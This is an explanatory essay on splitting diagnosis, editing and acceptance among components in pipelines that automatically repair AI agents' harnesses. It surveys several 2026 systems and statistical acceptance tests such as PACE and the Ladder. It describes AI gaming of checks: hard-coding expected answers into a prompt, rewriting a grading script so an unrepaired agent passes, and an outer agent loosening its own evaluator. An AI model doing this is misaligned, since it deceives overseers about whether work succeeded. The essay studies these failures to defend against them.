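# Separation of Duties in AI-Assisted Development: Splitting Diagnosis, Modification and Acceptance

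## The three jobs and why they might be kept apart

In an AI-assisted development pipeline, language models help find and repair faults in a program. The program is often itself an AI agent, a language model that works through a task in many steps and calls tools such as a database search or a command line. The prompts, tools and control code around the model make up its harness. Editing the harness changes how the agent behaves, so a pipeline can make repairs there without retraining the model.

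Each cycle begins with the agent attempting a set of tasks and failing at some. Diagnosis is working out why those runs failed from their records. Modification is writing a change to the code, prompt, tools or configuration. Acceptance is making the binding decision to keep or discard that change. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes the same cycle and adds deployment as a fourth stage. The proposer is the component that writes candidate changes, whether or not it also diagnoses. The gate is the component or rule that decides whether to keep them.

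A developer need not use a different component for each of these jobs. In *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the agent's own model studies the agent's failures and proposes edits, which are accepted only if the test results satisfy a fixed rule. Other pipelines divide the work further, following the accounting principle of separation of duties, under which whoever does a piece of work should not also approve it.

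### An invented example

In a made-up example, an online shop has an agent that answers customers' questions about their orders. The agent's lookup tool returns ten orders at a time, newest first, with a marker when there are more. The agent reads only the first page. It answers thirty-five of forty test questions correctly, and the five it misses all concern older orders. When a customer asks about a coffee grinder they bought in March, the agent replies that they never bought one.

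There are two candidate edits. The paging edit makes the tool keep fetching pages until the marker disappears. The answer-key edit adds five lines to the agent's prompt, each giving the right answer to one of the five failed questions. Both edits score five out of five on a rerun of the failed questions and forty out of forty on a rerun of the full set.

A good diagnosis would tell them apart before anyone ran a test. In all five failures, and in none of the thirty-five successes, the order in question is below the tenth row, and the agent called the tool once, received a marker for further pages and made no second call. A diagnoser that stops at "wrong answer about the coffee grinder" has described only a symptom, which the answer-key edit does remove. One failed run would also be weak evidence for the paging theory. As Shah and Kathrotia point out, a single failure mixes random slips, such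 as a tool that timed out once, with structural faults in the harness, and it takes several runs, passing and failing, to distinguish them. They would also have the diagnoser ask whether the harness is at fault at all. If the agent had the second page and still misread the order on every retry, the weakness would be in the model, and the right proposal would be no edit.

The proposer has to notice that a prompt line containing one customer's order number cannot help any other customer. It should also notice that, with the paging edit, a wholesale buyer with 4,000 orders triggers 400 calls to the tool, which may time out or return more text than the agent can handle. If a question about that buyer's latest order worked before the edit and fails after it, the edit has caused a regression.

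The gate can't distinguish the two edits using only the forty questions, because they tie on those. It also needs a question that wasn't used to develop either edit, such as one about the twenty-third of a different customer's thirty orders, which the paging edit passes and the answer-key edit fails. It needs to test the wholesale buyer's case as well, or it will accept the paging edit without checking for its drawbacks. Accepting the answer-key edit would be a false commit, an accepted change that brings no real improvement.

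### Separation of duties among people

Separation of duties is much older than software. In a careful accounts office, the clerk who receives customers' payments does not also write off unpaid bills, because someone who did both could pocket a payment and hide the theft by cancelling the customer's debt. Banks use a version called the maker-checker rule, in which one employee enters a transaction and a second must confirm it before it goes through. The purpose is to prevent both fraud and error, since the second employee may catch a mistyped amount.

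*Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), asks federal managers to consider separating authority, custody and accounting. For information technology, GAO wants no one person to control all critical stages of a process. Changes to a system go through authorization, documentation, testing and independent review, to give reasonable assurance that they are necessary and work as intended. These checks are close to what the gate in an AI pipeline does. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, which reproduces part of a US security standard, adds a computing-specific rule that the staff who administer access to a system should not also administer its audit functions.

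Separating duties takes effort and causes delay, because a second person has to read the work before the transaction can proceed. Small offices may not have a second person, and GAO accepts that if managers design another control to cover the risk.

In software pipelines, a separate checker uses extra tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) and can block correct work. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, had an independent AI verifier check small programs that another agent had written. Each check used between about 67,000 and 126,000 tokens, in addition to those the builder had used. Every finished program was correct, but a gate that treated all the tests from the most thorough verifier setup as valid blocked 14 of 15. Some of those blocks came from a bug in the experiment's own test runner. With the bug fixed, the count fell to 8, and with only valid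 tests counted, it was 2. Macedo (2026), in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, classified fifty published recipes for running coding agents unattended and found that 78% used a single agent, while 18% split maker from checker. Developers who publish their methods seem either to find the overhead high or not to have thought about it.

### Where the analogy with people is weak

Separation of duties works on people partly because they have separate interests. A dishonest clerk must persuade the checker to join in, and the checker has a job and a reputation to lose. Both US standards identify collusion as what defeats the arrangement. Two copies of one language model have no separate jobs or reputations to lose, so this deterrent is missing. Developers can partly imitate it. Sion and April ask that the builder's control loop be unable to start, configure or stop the verifier, and that nobody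 reward the verifier for a passing result, because that would give it the builder's incentive.

Shared mistakes are the harder problem because they can happen without collusion. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when models graded other models, each judge inflated the scores of those less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it agreed with that answer. A judge that is a copy of the model it grades seems even more likely to agree with that model's mistakes.

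Adding more AI judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges and concluded that the ten carried about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. Under the standard formula for averaging equally correlated measurements, n judges with correlation r are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges. That gives 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, for the ten judges in the study, and 1 for any number of judges whose errors are perfectly correlated.

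In another respect, duties are easier to separate between AI models than between people. Colleagues talk, and *Artificial Organisations* (2026) observes that information leaks between people despite procedures meant to contain it. But a developer can start a model in an empty session and give it access only to selected files.

### Four dangers

The answer-key edit is a crude case of overfitting, which is a gain on the data used to make or choose changes that does not appear on new data. Sion and April define a related quantity, the evaluation gap, as the probability of passing the tests that the builder could see minus the probability of passing hidden tests drawn from the same specification. If the answer-key edit passes all five questions it was written for and none of five new ones about older orders, the gap on those questions is 100 percentage points. Overfitting can also happen without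 cheating. If a gate scores a hundred edits on the same twenty questions and keeps the best, part of that edit's lead is probably luck, and a hundred more rounds make the overfitting worse.

People may also keep a change because its explanation sounds right. Suppose a third edit for the shop adds a prompt line telling the agent to check order histories thoroughly, with a persuasive paragraph on how agents tend to rush. Suppose the test set also contains two questions that the agent answers correctly half the time whatever its prompt says, and both failed in the last run. After any edit, even a corrected comma, at least one of them will pass three times out of four, which would look like evidence for the explanation. An edit kept on that basis is an unjustified change, meaning one kept without sound evidence that it improves what it was meant to improve. A single harmless line matters little,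 but Shah and Kathrotia describe instruction files that fill up over many rounds with ad hoc rules, some contradicting others. Macedo recommends making one change per round, rerunning the checks and keeping the change only if nothing else regressed, so that a better score can be traced to one cause.

Letting an author approve their own work again risks overfitting, because an agent that may stop once its tests pass has a target other than a correct program. Sion and April add two failures that can occur without that pressure. In one, the author misreads the specification and builds the misreading into both the program and its tests. If the shop's agent-builder had wrongly assumed that "orders" excluded cancelled ones, the code would skip them and the tests would pass because they expected it to. In the other, the program is correct but the author tested only what came to mind, so a later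 change can break the untested part without anyone noticing.

The last danger is that the proposer alters the test instead of the product. If it can write to the grading script, it can change the expected answer about the coffee grinder to "the customer never bought one", and the old agent will pass without being repaired. Macedo lists this, along with hard-coding the expected output, among the known ways agents pass a check without meeting its purpose. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping grading scripts and logs in read-only storage, outside the area where the agent works.

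### Kinds of data and kinds of separation

The usual defence against overfitting is to divide the tasks into three sets. Diagnosis data are the tasks whose failures the diagnoser or proposer may inspect. Gate data are the tasks that the gate uses to accept or reject changes. Final test data are used only to measure the result, not to write or choose any change. In the shop, the forty questions would be diagnosis data, thirty others might go to the gate, and a further thirty would be set aside until the work was over. This last set is necessary because each decision the gate makes leaves its questions less reliable as a measure of the agent. The surviving version was chosen for doing well on those questions, so its score on them runs high. Papers variously call gate data validation, development or held-out data, but Shah and Kathrotia use "development" for diagnosis data.

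"Separate components" can mean five different things, and each bears on different dangers.

| Kind of separation | What it consists of | In the shop | Danger it could address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Different instructions for different jobs, possibly in one session of one model | One session diagnoses, edits and judges, with new instructions each time | Plausible stories, if the judging instructions demand evidence |
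| Context | Different sessions, so that one component does not see another's reasoning | A fresh session judges the edit without the proposer's argument for it | Plausible stories; approving one's own work |
| Information | Particular data kept from a component | The proposer never gets the gate's thirty questions | Fitting the data used for judging |
| Model | Different underlying models for different jobs | One model writes the edit and another judges it | Approving one's own work, so far as the models' mistakes differ |
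| Permission | Technical limits that stop a component from doing another's job | The proposer cannot write to the grading script or install its own edit | Altering the test; approving one's own work |

Role separation takes the least effort and seems the weakest, because a model asked to judge an edit it has just argued for still has that argument in its context. A fresh session removes the argument but not the model's habits, so if the specification is easy to misread, the model may well misread it the same way again.

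Separating information can mean limiting what the checker sees as well as what the proposer sees. *Artificial Organisations* describes a document-writing system with two checkers. The Corroborator has the source materials and looks for claims they do not support, while the Critic has no access to the sources and judges only whether the text is well argued. For software, Sion and April limit the builder's feedback to the input that made its program fail and a statement of what went wrong. The builder never sees the test code, so that it does not start fitting its program to the verifier's tests.

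They also forbid the verifier to repair what it finds, on the grounds that a verifier that makes repairs becomes a second builder. *LoopSkill* (2026), a control system for coding agents, enforces a similar rule through permissions that let its reviewer inspect the work and decide on it but not edit it. According to the paper, this restriction establishes exactly which piece of work the reviewer judged and who produced it, but does not reduce errors of judgment. Locking a grading script has the same limit, because the lock also protects bad tests from being changed.

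In practice, the kinds of separation tend to occur together. A developer who uses another company's model to judge the work will usually start it in a new session, give it different instructions and perhaps show it different files. If the result is better than what a single agent produces alone, any of those changes may be the reason.

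## How current systems divide the work

Systems that automatically repair an agent's harness differ in whose model writes the repairs. In thirteen of the sixteen entries that Shah and Kathrotia tabulate, a separate coding model edits the agent's harness, as also happens in Agentic Harness Engineering. In the other three, which include Self-Harness and the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent's own model does the editing. Shah and Kathrotia think self-editing works when the agent is already good at programming, and recommend a separate editor for small models and for agents built for other work, such as robotics.

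Self-Harness separates duties to a considerable degree without using a second model, even though it lets an agent edit its own harness.

### Self-Harness step by step

Zhang and colleagues start with a fixed model, a deliberately sparse harness and a benchmark whose tasks have automatic pass-or-fail checks. Before the first run, they divide the tasks into two sets. The "held-in" tasks are the diagnosis data, and the system studies failures on them. The "held-out" tasks are the gate data, which the system uses only to accept or reject edits and never shows to the proposer.

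In each round, the agent attempts all the held-in tasks, and the system gives every failed run a signature with three parts: why the automatic check rejected the result, how the agent's behaviour contributed to the rejection, and the general habit behind that behaviour. Two runs join the same group only if all three parts match. For example, two runs might both time out, one because the agent kept repeating a failing command and the other because it spent its time on one very large download. Grouping by the final error would put them together, even though a rule against repeating commands would help only the first.

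The system ranks the groups by size and by how likely a harness edit is to help, then compiles an evidence bundle. For each group, the bundle gives the number of runs, example tasks, the shared symptoms, the check output and the suspected habit. It prescribes no edit, which Zhang and colleagues present as a way of keeping the evaluator distinct from the optimizer. It is unclear how independent the diagnosis is. Matching signatures is mechanical, but naming the habit behind a failure takes judgment, and Zhang and colleagues attribute this stage to the agent in their introduction but to an "evaluation system" in their description of the method.

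The agent's model then acts as the proposer. It receives the evidence bundle instead of the raw logs, along with the parts of the harness it may edit, records of behaviour worth preserving and summaries of earlier attempts. It writes several different edits, each as small as possible and aimed at one failure mechanism. It attaches a note to each edit describing the failure, the part of the harness changed, the expected effect and what might break. The proposer can also leave a group of failures alone if they seem to come from the difficulty of the task or the limits of the model.

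For the model MiniMax M2.5, three edits remained in the final harness for command-line tasks. One adds an instruction to create a rough version of the required output file early and improve it later. Another specifies which content labels the agent should use with certain tools. The third adds a message after fifty tool calls, instructing the agent to stop repeating itself and choose the smallest remaining step.

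Acceptance is a calculation. Let Δ_in be the number of passes on the held-in tasks with the edited harness, minus the number with the current harness, and let Δ_out be the same difference on the held-out tasks. The gate accepts an edit only if

Δ_in ≥ 0, Δ_out ≥ 0 and max(Δ_in, Δ_out) > 0.

The gate accepts an edit only if it improves results on the held-in or held-out tasks and worsens neither. One extra pass on either set is enough if the other set does not get worse, but an edit that gains ten passes on the held-in tasks and loses one on the held-out tasks is rejected. To reduce the effect of luck, the agent attempts every task twice under each harness, and the gate compares each set's total passes across both attempts.

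If several edits pass in the same round, the published algorithm merges them and adopts the merged harness without testing it first. The next round begins by scoring that harness, but only to set a baseline for new candidates. If two accepted edits interfere with each other and reduce the score, the system therefore gives later edits a lower baseline to beat instead of undoing the merge. Shah and Kathrotia give an example of such interference, in which a new filter that shortens tool output cuts off the error message that a new checking step needs.

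### What Self-Harness achieved

Zhang and colleagues tested three models on three benchmarks. They used 64 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench-2.0, 100 reported bugs in real software projects from SWE-bench Verified, and 180 AppWorld errands across simulated apps for payments, music and so on. Pass rates rose on both sets in all nine combinations of model and benchmark.

| Benchmark | Model | Held-in pass rate, before and after | Held-out pass rate, before and after |
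|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-2.0 | MiniMax M2.5 | 43.0% → 50.0% | 40.5% → 61.9% |
| Terminal-Bench-2.0 | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 15.1% → 36.0% | 23.8% → 38.1% |
| Terminal-Bench-2.0 | GLM-5 | 47.7% → 57.0% | 42.9% → 57.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | MiniMax M2.5 | 51.5% → 58.2% | 34.8% → 40.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 20.1% → 42.5% | 18.2% → 39.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified | GLM-5 | 53.7% → 58.2% | 48.5% → 50.0% |
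| AppWorld | MiniMax M2.5 | 51.7% → 62.8% | 45.6% → 55.0% |
| AppWorld | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25.0% → 60.0% | 20.0% → 44.4% |
| AppWorld | GLM-5 | 47.8% → 92.2% | 41.1% → 77.8% |

GLM-5 made the largest gain on AppWorld, where its pass rate across both sets combined rose from 44.4% to 85.0%. Two new rules in the final harness required the agent to work out whether a task asked for an answer or only for an action, and to read every page of a list before changing any records. In one payment task, the agent had previously read only the first page of transactions and added an unrequested written answer. With the new rules, it read all the pages, changed all twelve records and left the answer blank. The fault and the repair are much the same as those in the invented shop.

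### What the Self-Harness results leave open

The gate used the held-out scores to select edits. It rejected any edit that lowered the held-out count, so the absence of losses on that set reflects the rule more than the edits. Luck in selection may also have inflated these scores, and Zhang and colleagues describe no final test data that would show by how much. For AppWorld, they drew the held-out tasks from the benchmark's official test questions, so the gate used some of those questions to select edits.

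This matters more for some results than for others. With GLM-5 on AppWorld, held-out successes rose from 74 to 140 out of 180 attempts, which is far too large a gain to explain by lucky selection. The same model's held-out gain on SWE-bench Verified, from 48.5% to 50.0%, is one extra success in 66 attempts, which chance can easily produce. The held-out gains are also decent evidence against the crudest overfitting, because a proposer can't write answers into a prompt for tasks it was never shown.

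It is harder to tell what caused the gains. Zhang and colleagues hold the model, tools and checks fixed, so the improvement must come from the harness. But they do not report, even in their appendices, a run without the gate or one in which the proposer gets raw failures instead of the grouped diagnosis. A single session that read the failed AppWorld runs, noticed the unread pages and fixed the prompt might have done just as well. The starting harness was also sparse, so many easy improvements were available.

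Shah and Kathrotia come closer to testing a gate, in a small experiment with bug-fixing tasks. In one arm, an outside model rewrote the whole harness at once with no gate. In the other, it edited one module at a time, and a gate checked each edit on eight tasks the editor had not seen. Both arms used the same twelve tasks for diagnosis and were tested on another forty. The ungated harness solved 17 of the forty and the gated one 16. When Shah and Kathrotia ran both harnesses unchanged on a stronger model, the ungated one solved 12 and the gated one 15.

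The difference in token use was much larger. On the original model, the ungated harness used about 452,000 tokens per task and the gated one about 47,000. The gate had rejected an edit that raised the limit on the agent's turns from 12 to 18. The edit helped on the diagnosis tasks, but it lowered accuracy on the gate's tasks and exceeded a cap on tokens. The ungated rewrite raised the same limit to 28. However, the gated arm also had the token cap, smaller edits and 100 trial runs during the search, against 24 for the ungated arm, and any of these could explain its lower token use. The accuracy differences, of one and three tasks out of forty, are too small to show an effect.

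### An editor that also diagnoses

In *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (Seong, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a Worker Agent attempts a task, an Evaluator Agent scores the attempt, and an Evolution Agent edits the worker's harness. The evaluator checks whether the worker's observations match the real state of the environment, checks the attempt against a list of success criteria, and writes a report on what went wrong. The Evolution Agent then reads all the reports so far, sorts the failures into recurring types, and edits whatever it identifies as the cause, which can include the choice of underlying model. The evaluator therefore explains individual runs, while the Evolution Agent both finds the patterns across runs and chooses the remedy.

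This saves a handover and gives the editor the whole history, but no other component checks its diagnosis before it starts editing. The gate is therefore the only check, and it is weak. It keeps a harness that beats the best score so far on the same single task. Scores depend first on whether the worker completed the task and then on how long it took. Once the worker can do the task, a slightly faster run counts as an improvement, even if the only cause was a faster network that day. Because there is no second task to check against, a harness for the invented shop could contain the answer about the coffee grinder and nothing else useful, and still get full marks.

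Seong and colleagues also propose an outer loop, in which another agent improves the improvement process over many tasks. This agent can rewrite the evaluator's prompt and the scoring function, and it keeps the version with the highest average score. But a more lenient evaluator would raise that average without making any worker better. The separation between editor and scorer in the inner loop doesn't prevent this, because the outer agent controls both. Seong and colleagues would measure the final system on unseen tasks, but that would expose the problem only if the outer agent didn't control the scoring there. They report no experiments, so the paper doesn't show how well the design works.

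### A diagnoser that limits the edit

*MetaVideoAgent* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) improves agents that answer multiple-choice questions about long videos. Two agents work only on diagnosis, and their conclusions restrict what the editor should change. GLM-5.2 handles the answering agent's reasoning, Qwen 3.7 Max handles diagnosis, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex makes the edits.

A Teacher Agent reviews each wrong answer using the correct answer and the video segment that contains the evidence, neither of which the answering agent ever gets. It works out what an agent needed to observe and infer to answer correctly. In one case, the question was how many fruits hung from the branches in a vase while a speaker said a certain sentence. The Teacher found the sentence at about 737 seconds, located the vase in the same scene and counted three fruits across several frames. It then searched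 the answering agent's record for the earliest step that could no longer lead to the right answer. That agent had produced several inconsistent counts and chosen four, which none of its observations supported.

A Diagnosis Agent combines these reviews, looks for recurring causes and picks one of the answering agent's five modules as mainly responsible. It passes the editor, Codex, a contract that names the module and the fault, limits which code may change and includes a few small tests. Codex changes that module and touches others only where the repair requires it. In one case, the answering agent would find a promising new stretch of video and then answer before looking at it. The Diagnosis Agent traced the fault to the handover between searching and reasoning. Codex changed those two modules and the memory that connects them, and left the other two modules unchanged.

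The gate runs basic code checks, then the small tests, then a full comparison on the same questions that the Teacher reviewed for its diagnosis. It can still catch some bad edits. One candidate treated every question containing "which of the following" as a question about actions, and so stopped checking colours and shapes. The gate rejected it because the full comparison showed losses on other questions. But a repair that fits only the 36 to 50 questions available for each type of video could pass.

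Cui and colleagues can check for that because they set aside 867 questions that never influenced any decision. On these questions, average accuracy across eight types of video rose from 38.44% to 51.47%. Unlike Self-Harness's held-out scores, these are true test results. They also tracked accuracy on the unseen questions from round to round, and it fell in nine of the 32 rounds. One of the largest drops came in the last round for television drama, where the number of correct answers fell from 55 to 48 out of 119. Some of these drops may be noise between runs, but they are also what one would expect from a gate that reuses the diagnosis data.

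Cui and colleagues also tried removing the Diagnosis Agent, though only for lecture videos and with one run of each version. The full system answered 71 of 119 unseen questions correctly and the reduced one 68. The Teacher's reviews stayed in place, so this tested only the effect of combining the reviews and limiting the edit, not diagnosis as a whole. Removing the reviews, the Diagnosis Agent and a step that searches published research for methods lowered the score to 57. But removing the research step alone lowered it to 58, so looking up better methods may have mattered more than explaining the failures. Cui and colleagues argue that the Diagnosis Agent gives later updates a consistent direction, but a difference of three questions is too small to show whether it does.

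### Auditing each repair

*Sports Agent* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a product used in mainland China that answers questions about players, games and statistics. The system has more checks between a proposed repair and its release than the other three systems do, and it also proposes repairs less readily.

Chen and colleagues' Feedback Engine scores answers and investigates errors. Two cases show how the remedy depends on where the fault lies. In the first, the agent reported that the basketball player Kobe Bryant had 920 regular-season wins instead of 836. Its instructions already limited the count to games he played in, but the database query didn't apply that limit. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend training the database model and leaving the instructions unchanged. In the second, the agent ranked players by career shooting percentage and required 2,000 attempted shots,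 when the standard is 2,000 successful ones. Its instructions didn't mention the requirement, so the remedy is to add it.

After a failure, the system records a repair intent, which lists the faulty part of the harness, the proposed action and the supporting cases. It makes the edit only after enough distinct cases support the same repair, which can take several days' worth of questions. A rule for the agent's general prompt needs support from more than one type of question, so that a problem with shooting statistics doesn't lead to a rule for every type.

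After the system drafts an edit, an independent model audits the text to check whether the evidence supports the edit, whether it stays within its scope and whether it hard-codes particular examples. Such an auditor could reject the shop's answer-key edit without running any tests. If the edit passes, the system runs the old and new harnesses on the same questions and checks for gains on the target cases, losses elsewhere and signs that the agent used the new instruction. An edit that fails the audit or the comparison goes back for a limited number of revisions.

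The system then combines the surviving edits and tests them together on held-out questions. This is the test that Self-Harness's merging step lacks. The combined version must also beat the current one by more than the scoring noise, whereas a single extra pass can be enough in Self-Harness. For cleaning up old instructions, Chen and colleagues reverse the burden of proof:

score(cleaned harness) ≥ score(selected harness) − ε,

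where ε is the largest loss they will tolerate, by default the same noise threshold. If every deletion had to raise the score, hardly any would pass and the harness would only grow. The risk is that small losses, each within the tolerance, add up over many rounds.

Two weaknesses remain in the separation. First, feedback from failed checks goes back to the editor and can reveal information about the held-out questions used in those checks. Second, the Feedback Engine both diagnoses faults and scores repairs. For example, when a user asked about Stephen Curry's career three-point shooting, the agent gave correct figures, but only for the regular season. The engine's convention was that career totals should include the playoffs, so the system added that instruction, and the average score on related held-out questions rose by 9.29 points. The convention seems reasonable, but if it were wrong,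 the same engine would have called for the edit and then scored it highly, and the auditor would have checked only the edit and not the convention behind it.

Across thirty versions of the harness, the overall score on a fixed test set rose from 78.2 to 89.0, with a peak of 89.5 at version 19. Chen and colleagues call regression tests on a fixed set essential to each release, so this set may have been used in the acceptance decisions. They do not report results for the loop without the independent audit. In a separate comparison on 500 questions, factual correctness rose from 75.8 to 86.3, but they had replaced both the database model and the harness.

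### The four designs side by side

The gates use different kinds of scores. Self-Harness uses the benchmarks' own automatic checks, and MetaVideoAgent uses multiple-choice questions with known answers. The other two use a model's assessment of the work, so they are more vulnerable to the shared mistakes that models make when grading one another.

Permission separation is the least developed kind. Zhang and colleagues let the proposer change only the file that defines the harness and keep the checks fixed. Cui and colleagues write limits on the edit into the contract but do not describe a mechanism that would stop Codex from exceeding them. Chen and colleagues test edits in an isolated copy, which protects the live product but does not by itself block an editor's access to the scoring.

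| System | Who diagnoses | Who edits | Who or what accepts | What each may see | Separation present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Harness, Zhang and colleagues | An evaluation system that groups failed runs | The agent's own model | A fixed rule on pass counts for two sets of tasks | Diagnoser: held-in runs. Editor: evidence bundle, editable parts, behaviour to preserve, earlier attempts. Gate: results on both sets | Role; context; information (held-out tasks hidden from the editor); permission (one editable file) |
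| The Last Harness You'll Ever Build, Seong and colleagues | Evaluator for each run; Evolution Agent across runs | Evolution Agent | Best evaluator score so far on the same task | Evaluator: task and run record. Editor: all reports, scores and earlier harnesses | Role; context. Models and permissions not specified |
| MetaVideoAgent, Cui and colleagues | Teacher for each question; Diagnosis Agent across questions | Codex | Code checks, small tests and a comparison on the diagnosis questions | Teacher: failed runs, correct answers, location of the evidence. Editor: contract, current agent, selected history. Gate: diagnosis questions | Role; context; model; information (final test questions hidden from all, but no separate gate questions) |
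| Sports Agent, Chen and colleagues | Feedback Engine | A drafting step limited to one type of edit at a time | Independent auditor, paired runs and a joint test, both scored by the Feedback Engine | Diagnoser and editor: one part of each batch of questions, plus feedback from failed checks. Auditor: the edit and its evidence. Gate: the held-out part | Role; context and model (for the auditor); information (held-out questions, apart from that feedback) |

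## Statistical theory of the decision to accept

A gate can be completely separate from the proposer and still accept useless edits, because a language model's answers vary from run to run. Suppose someone corrects a comma in the invented shop's prompt without changing the agent's accuracy. The gate runs its thirty questions with both prompts. Twenty get the same result both times. The other ten flip, and each is as likely to go from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

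The most common rule, greedy acceptance, keeps an edit if the score rose. It accepts the comma whenever six or more of the ten flips are gains, which happens in 386 of the 1,024 equally likely patterns, or 38% of the time. Under a rule like Self-Harness's, the score must not fall on either of two sets and must rise on at least one. This rule still accepts the comma 33% of the time if ten answers flip in each set. Over five useless edits, the greedy rule has a 91% chance of accepting at least one, and the two-set rule has an 86% chance. The percentages for the shop are illustrative calculations, not results from a study.

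A larger gate set doesn't solve this problem. With 300 questions and a hundred flips, greedy acceptance keeps the comma 46% of the time, more often than with a smaller set, because exact ties are rarer. The extra questions do help reject harmful edits. If only 40% of the flips are gains, the greedy rule accepts the edit 17% of the time with ten flips and less than 2% with a hundred. To keep out edits that do nothing, the gate has to require that gains exceed losses by a set margin.

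The right margin depends on what the proposer usually produces. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, adapt a standard result for a gate that draws fresh questions and makes independent measurement errors:

required gain = −μ × e² / s²

Here μ is the average true effect of a proposed edit, s is the spread of the true effects, and e is the spread of the measurement error. If μ is −2 points, s is 3 and e is 5, the gate should accept only edits with a measured gain above about 5.6 points. Greedy acceptance is the best rule only if μ is zero. In Hu and Tang's experiments, where Qwen models rewrote their own instructions, the first rewrite of a one-sentence prompt often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites improved on the version they would have replaced.

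### How decisions leak the gate data

These calculations assume that the edit is independent of the gate's questions. That assumption becomes less reliable over many rounds, even if the proposer never sees a question, because every acceptance or rejection depends on the hidden data.

Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, gives a simple example. A gate picks one task at random from a list, keeps it secret and reuses it for every candidate. Each candidate can do exactly one task on the list, and no two can do the same one. With eight tasks, the first candidate has a one-in-eight chance of passing. If it fails, the next has a one-in-seven chance, and by the eighth attempt some candidate is certain to have passed, although it can do only one task in eight. If the gate picked a task at random each time, the chance of at least one pass in eight attempts would be 66%.

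*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studies a more efficient attack on machine-learning competitions, in which contestants predict hidden labels and a public leaderboard shows their scores. A contestant without a model submits many sets of random guesses, keeps those that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. Each remaining set matches the leaderboard's labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these slight advantages. After k submissions against n labels, the false advantage is on the order of √(k/n). In Blum and Hardt's simulation, the leaderboard used 4,000 of 12,000 labels. The combined guesses scored well on those 4,000 but no better than chance on the other 8,000.

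Putting the proposer and gate in separate components therefore doesn't make the evidence fresh again, but it does limit how much information about that evidence reaches the proposer. A bare accept-or-reject answer carries at most one bit, a precise score carries more, and written feedback on a failed check, which Sports Agent returns to its editor, can carry more still.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues studied the problem of choosing each analysis after seeing the results of earlier ones on the same data in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014). Their *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes a reusable holdout, which the analyst can query only through a procedure called Thresholdout. For each query, Thresholdout compares the answer on the training data with the answer on the hidden data. If the two roughly agree, it returns the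 training answer, which discloses very little about the hidden data. If they differ by more than a noisy threshold, it returns the hidden-data answer with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. The answers are accurate with high probability, even when the analyst adapts to them, until the budget runs out and Thresholdout stops answering.

Blum and Hardt's Ladder needs no such cutoff because it promises less. It releases a new score only if a submission beats the best so far by at least a fixed step, and otherwise repeats the old best score. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so there can be only about 1/step releases, however many submissions arrive. That keeps the number of possible feedback histories small enough for an ordinary statistical bound to cover them all. With a suitable step, the reported best score stays within an error of the order of

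(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

of the true best, with high probability. The number of submissions enters only through a logarithm, whereas under the ordinary leaderboard the attack's error grows with its square root.

The drawback of the Ladder is that a contestant learns nothing about a submission that doesn't beat the previous best by at least the step, even if it is slightly better. The error also shrinks only with the cube root of the amount of data, so halving it takes about eight times as much data, leaving the logarithm aside, compared with four times for a submission chosen in advance. When Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 submissions from a real photo-rating competition, the Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard, which had overfitted little. The attack is the worst case, and contestants who are trying to build a good model may overfit far less.

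### PACE, a test by betting

*PACE* (Shawn, 2026) applies a sequential test to the acceptance decision. Its acceptance gate runs the current version and the candidate on the same questions and discards those that both get right or both get wrong. Each remaining question counts as a win or a loss for the candidate. If the candidate is no better than the current version, a win should be no more likely than a loss.

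The test then bets on the candidate. It starts with a stake E of 1 and wagers a fraction λ of the stake on each untied question:

after a win, E becomes E × (1 + λ)

after a loss, E becomes E × (1 − λ)

The gate accepts the candidate as soon as the stake E reaches 1/α, where α is the tolerable chance of a false commit, and rejects it if the questions run out first. For a useless candidate the bets are fair at best, so the stake does not grow on average. If α is 0.05, the threshold is 20. Such a stake, which starts at 1 and can't go negative, has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, since otherwise its average would exceed 1. This bound, Ville's inequality, holds however often the gate checks the stake, so the gate can stop early without weakening the guarantee.

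Shawn uses λ = 0.5 and α = 0.05, so the threshold is 20 and each win multiplies the stake by 1.5. Seven straight wins bring the stake to 17.1 and eight bring it to 25.6, so acceptance takes eight wins if there are no losses. A single loss halves the stake and raises the requirement to ten wins.

The table gives the chance that each of three edits to the shop's agent is accepted, assuming ten answers flip (ten in each set for the two-set rule).

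| True share of flips that are gains | Greedy rule | Two-set rule | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (harmful) | 17% | 9% | under 0.1% |
| 50% (useless) | 38% | 33% | 0.4% |
| 80% (clearly useful) | 97% | 99% | 17% |

PACE almost never accepts the comma, but with so few questions it also rejects most good repairs. For smaller gains, even unlimited data may not help. With λ fixed at 0.5, the stake tends to grow only if the candidate wins more than about 63% of the untied questions. An edit that wins 60% is a real improvement, but its stake tends to shrink, so it passes only with a lucky streak. With a smaller bet, PACE would eventually detect the improvement, but it would need more wins to accept an obvious repair.

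### What PACE achieved

Shawn tested PACE on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, mostly on grade-school arithmetic problems. Another model proposed one prompt edit per round. The gate used the same 40 questions throughout. Shawn audited each decision on a separate pool of 120 questions, which did not influence the decision, and counted a commit as false if accuracy on that pool did not rise.

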